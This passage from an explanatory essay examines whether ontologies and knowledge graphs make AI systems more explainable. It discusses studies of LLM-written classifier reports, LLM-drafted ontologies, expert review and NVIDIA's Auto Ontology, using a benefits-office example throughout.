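Russo and colleagues also tested whether the ontology itself improves the reports. A language model wrote reports on five randomly chosen classes, using the same experimental results supplied in three formats: a text summary, a flat JSON file, and the ontology, which the model could query. Four other language models and 30 people then rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation was grounded in a set of images.

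| | Text summary | JSON | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four language models | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| People | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.70 |

Every judge rated the ontology highest, which is encouraging, but the differences rest on little evidence. If each language model rated each report once, as the published averages suggest, then the gap between ChatGPT 5.2's average ratings for the ontology and the text summary (4.80 against 4.60) amounts to one point on one report. The human raters, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and had no special expertise, preferred the ontology to the text by only 0.15. Russo and colleagues say that the human ratings aren't a formal user study and served to check the language models' judgements.

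The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from that of structured queries, which the model could use only in the ontology version. The gain may come from the model's ability to query for the right averages, and an ordinary database might have done as well. OWL's logic contributed little here, since Russo and colleagues used a reasoner only to check that the finished graph was consistent.

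Another problem is that the raters compared reports with images. A person can tell from a picture of a macaw whether a report sounds sensible, but not whether the classifier works as the report describes. A stronger test would ask people to use the report to predict how the classifier would score new edited images, then compare their predictions with the actual scores.

Mara's office could test its own language model by changing one item at a time in many applicants' files, then store the results in the same way and query them by item. These records would describe how the model behaves on files like these, and the office would have to repeat the trials whenever it replaced the model.

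### Who builds the ontology and keeps it correct

For all these uses, somebody has to write the ontology and keep it up to date. *MASEO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) describes ontology development as complex, labour-intensive work that often requires substantial expertise. Language models can now write a first draft cheaply. For UniProt, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each ontology for less than one US dollar.

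The drafts vary a lot, however. Three that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the same summary, with the real names included, flagged 3.2%, 6.6% and 24.3% of correct answers. Ontologies by two open-weight models did worse on the artificial tests, flagging about 60% of correct queries on average, compared with about 10% for Claude Opus 5.5. Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, had a language model build ontologies from insurance contracts. The model's failures included redundant structure and poor use of standard design patterns, so somebody still needs to review drafts like these.

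*Enabling Ethical AI* (McGee, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of such a review. AI agents propose knowledge structures from an organisation's data. Experts then validate, correct and extend them, and their feedback improves later models. McGee and colleagues report that this captures knowledge that staff have never written down, gives better and more efficient responses, and reduces "institutional amnesia". According to the Digital Twin Hub, which runs events for people who work with data, McGee leads ontology innovation at Kaiasm and helps organisations adopt ontologies, so McGee has an interest in the approach succeeding.

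This could have helped Mara. Suppose an agent reads the office's forms and proposes that the income field holds a weekly amount. An experienced caseworker would know, even if nobody had ever written it down, that most applicants enter a monthly amount, and would correct the definition before any program used it.

Some proposals can't be corrected this way. If an agent infers from past decisions that speed outweighs accuracy, the caseworker can confirm only that the office has acted as though it does, and a button marked "approve" can easily turn that confirmation into an endorsement. Experts can also spot a wrong definition more easily than a missing one. In Orzechowski and colleagues' study, missing declarations caused most of the audited false alarms, even though specialists had curated the ontologies.

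McGee and colleagues argue that AI agents should make "justifiable" decisions, grounded in explicit evidence and reasoning rather than explained afterwards. This is a reasonable aim for an office that has to defend its decisions. But explicit grounds, like the reason stored in the letter template, show how a decision arose only if the system used them to make it.

The cost of experts' time is harder to estimate than the cost of the drafts. Matching the 115 terms on the private graph took an expert about a minute and a half per term, and that only involved pairing names. Deciding whether an axiom is true, or whether a norm has exceptions, would take much longer. The work also continues after the first version. *govuk-ai-accelerator*, a technical overview from June 2026, describes the system that generates ontologies for GOV.UK, the British government's website, so that a new team can take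 it over. The system is split across several code repositories, including a generator and a validator. An office that adopted an ontology would also need a plan for maintaining it, because a change in the housing statute could make some of its axioms false.

### "More explainable AI"

Companies often present ontologies and knowledge graphs as a route to explainable AI. *Ontologies*, from the consultancy EY, says that ontologies enable "explainable, governed and scalable" AI agents for companies that sell consumer products. In SiliconANGLE's *Knowledge graph architecture for enterprise AI* (2026), Shan Rizvi of the company Thumos Care says that knowledge graphs give businesses traceable and auditable AI reasoning. The description of *Auto Ontology*, a free software framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA, promises "more explainable AI" for language models and agents.

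*Auto Ontology, Python Algorithms, and Fine-Tuning AI* (Krispin, 2026) describes Auto Ontology, software that reads the structure of a company's databases and generates an ontology linking business terms to tables and columns. People refine and certify these definitions. When somebody asks a question, the software writes a database query in SQL, checks it against the certified definitions, and returns the query and reasoning steps behind the answer. It can also report that the data don't cover the question.

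Returning the query is useful because it shows how the answer was computed. If Mara's lawyer asks how many incomplete claims the office refused in March, the database computes the number from the query. The query therefore explains the number faithfully, provided that no model alters the result before it reaches the lawyer. If a language model wrote the accompanying reasoning steps, they aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

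The query may still not answer the lawyer's question, and the UniProt results give reason for caution. One query might count refusal letters and another the people who received them, and the checks that Orzechowski and colleagues tested could not distinguish such queries. Auto Ontology may do better, because a team can certify one SQL expression as the meaning of "refusals", and a program can compare a new query with that expression. This should help with questions the team has anticipated, but not if the model picks the wrong certified term or applies the right one to the wrong month.

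Auto Ontology also gives the same definitions to the model and to the check. When Orzechowski and colleagues put the curated ontology in the models' prompts, the share of remaining wrong answers that the curated check caught was 14.3 percentage points lower than when the prompts contained the data-derived ontology. They didn't plan this comparison in advance, but the result makes sense. A model given the definitions will tend to avoid the mistakes those definitions can reveal, so a check based on them will catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. A customer who wanted an independent check would need a different source for it, such as a person who reads both the question and the query.

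The claim of explainability is therefore fair for numbers that a database calculates from a visible query, but it would need separate evidence for an agent's other decisions. With Auto Ontology, Mara's lawyer could find out how many people on her street the office had refused and check how the software had counted them. The query would not show why scorer-4 gave her 41 points, or whether that score should have disqualified her from the benefit.
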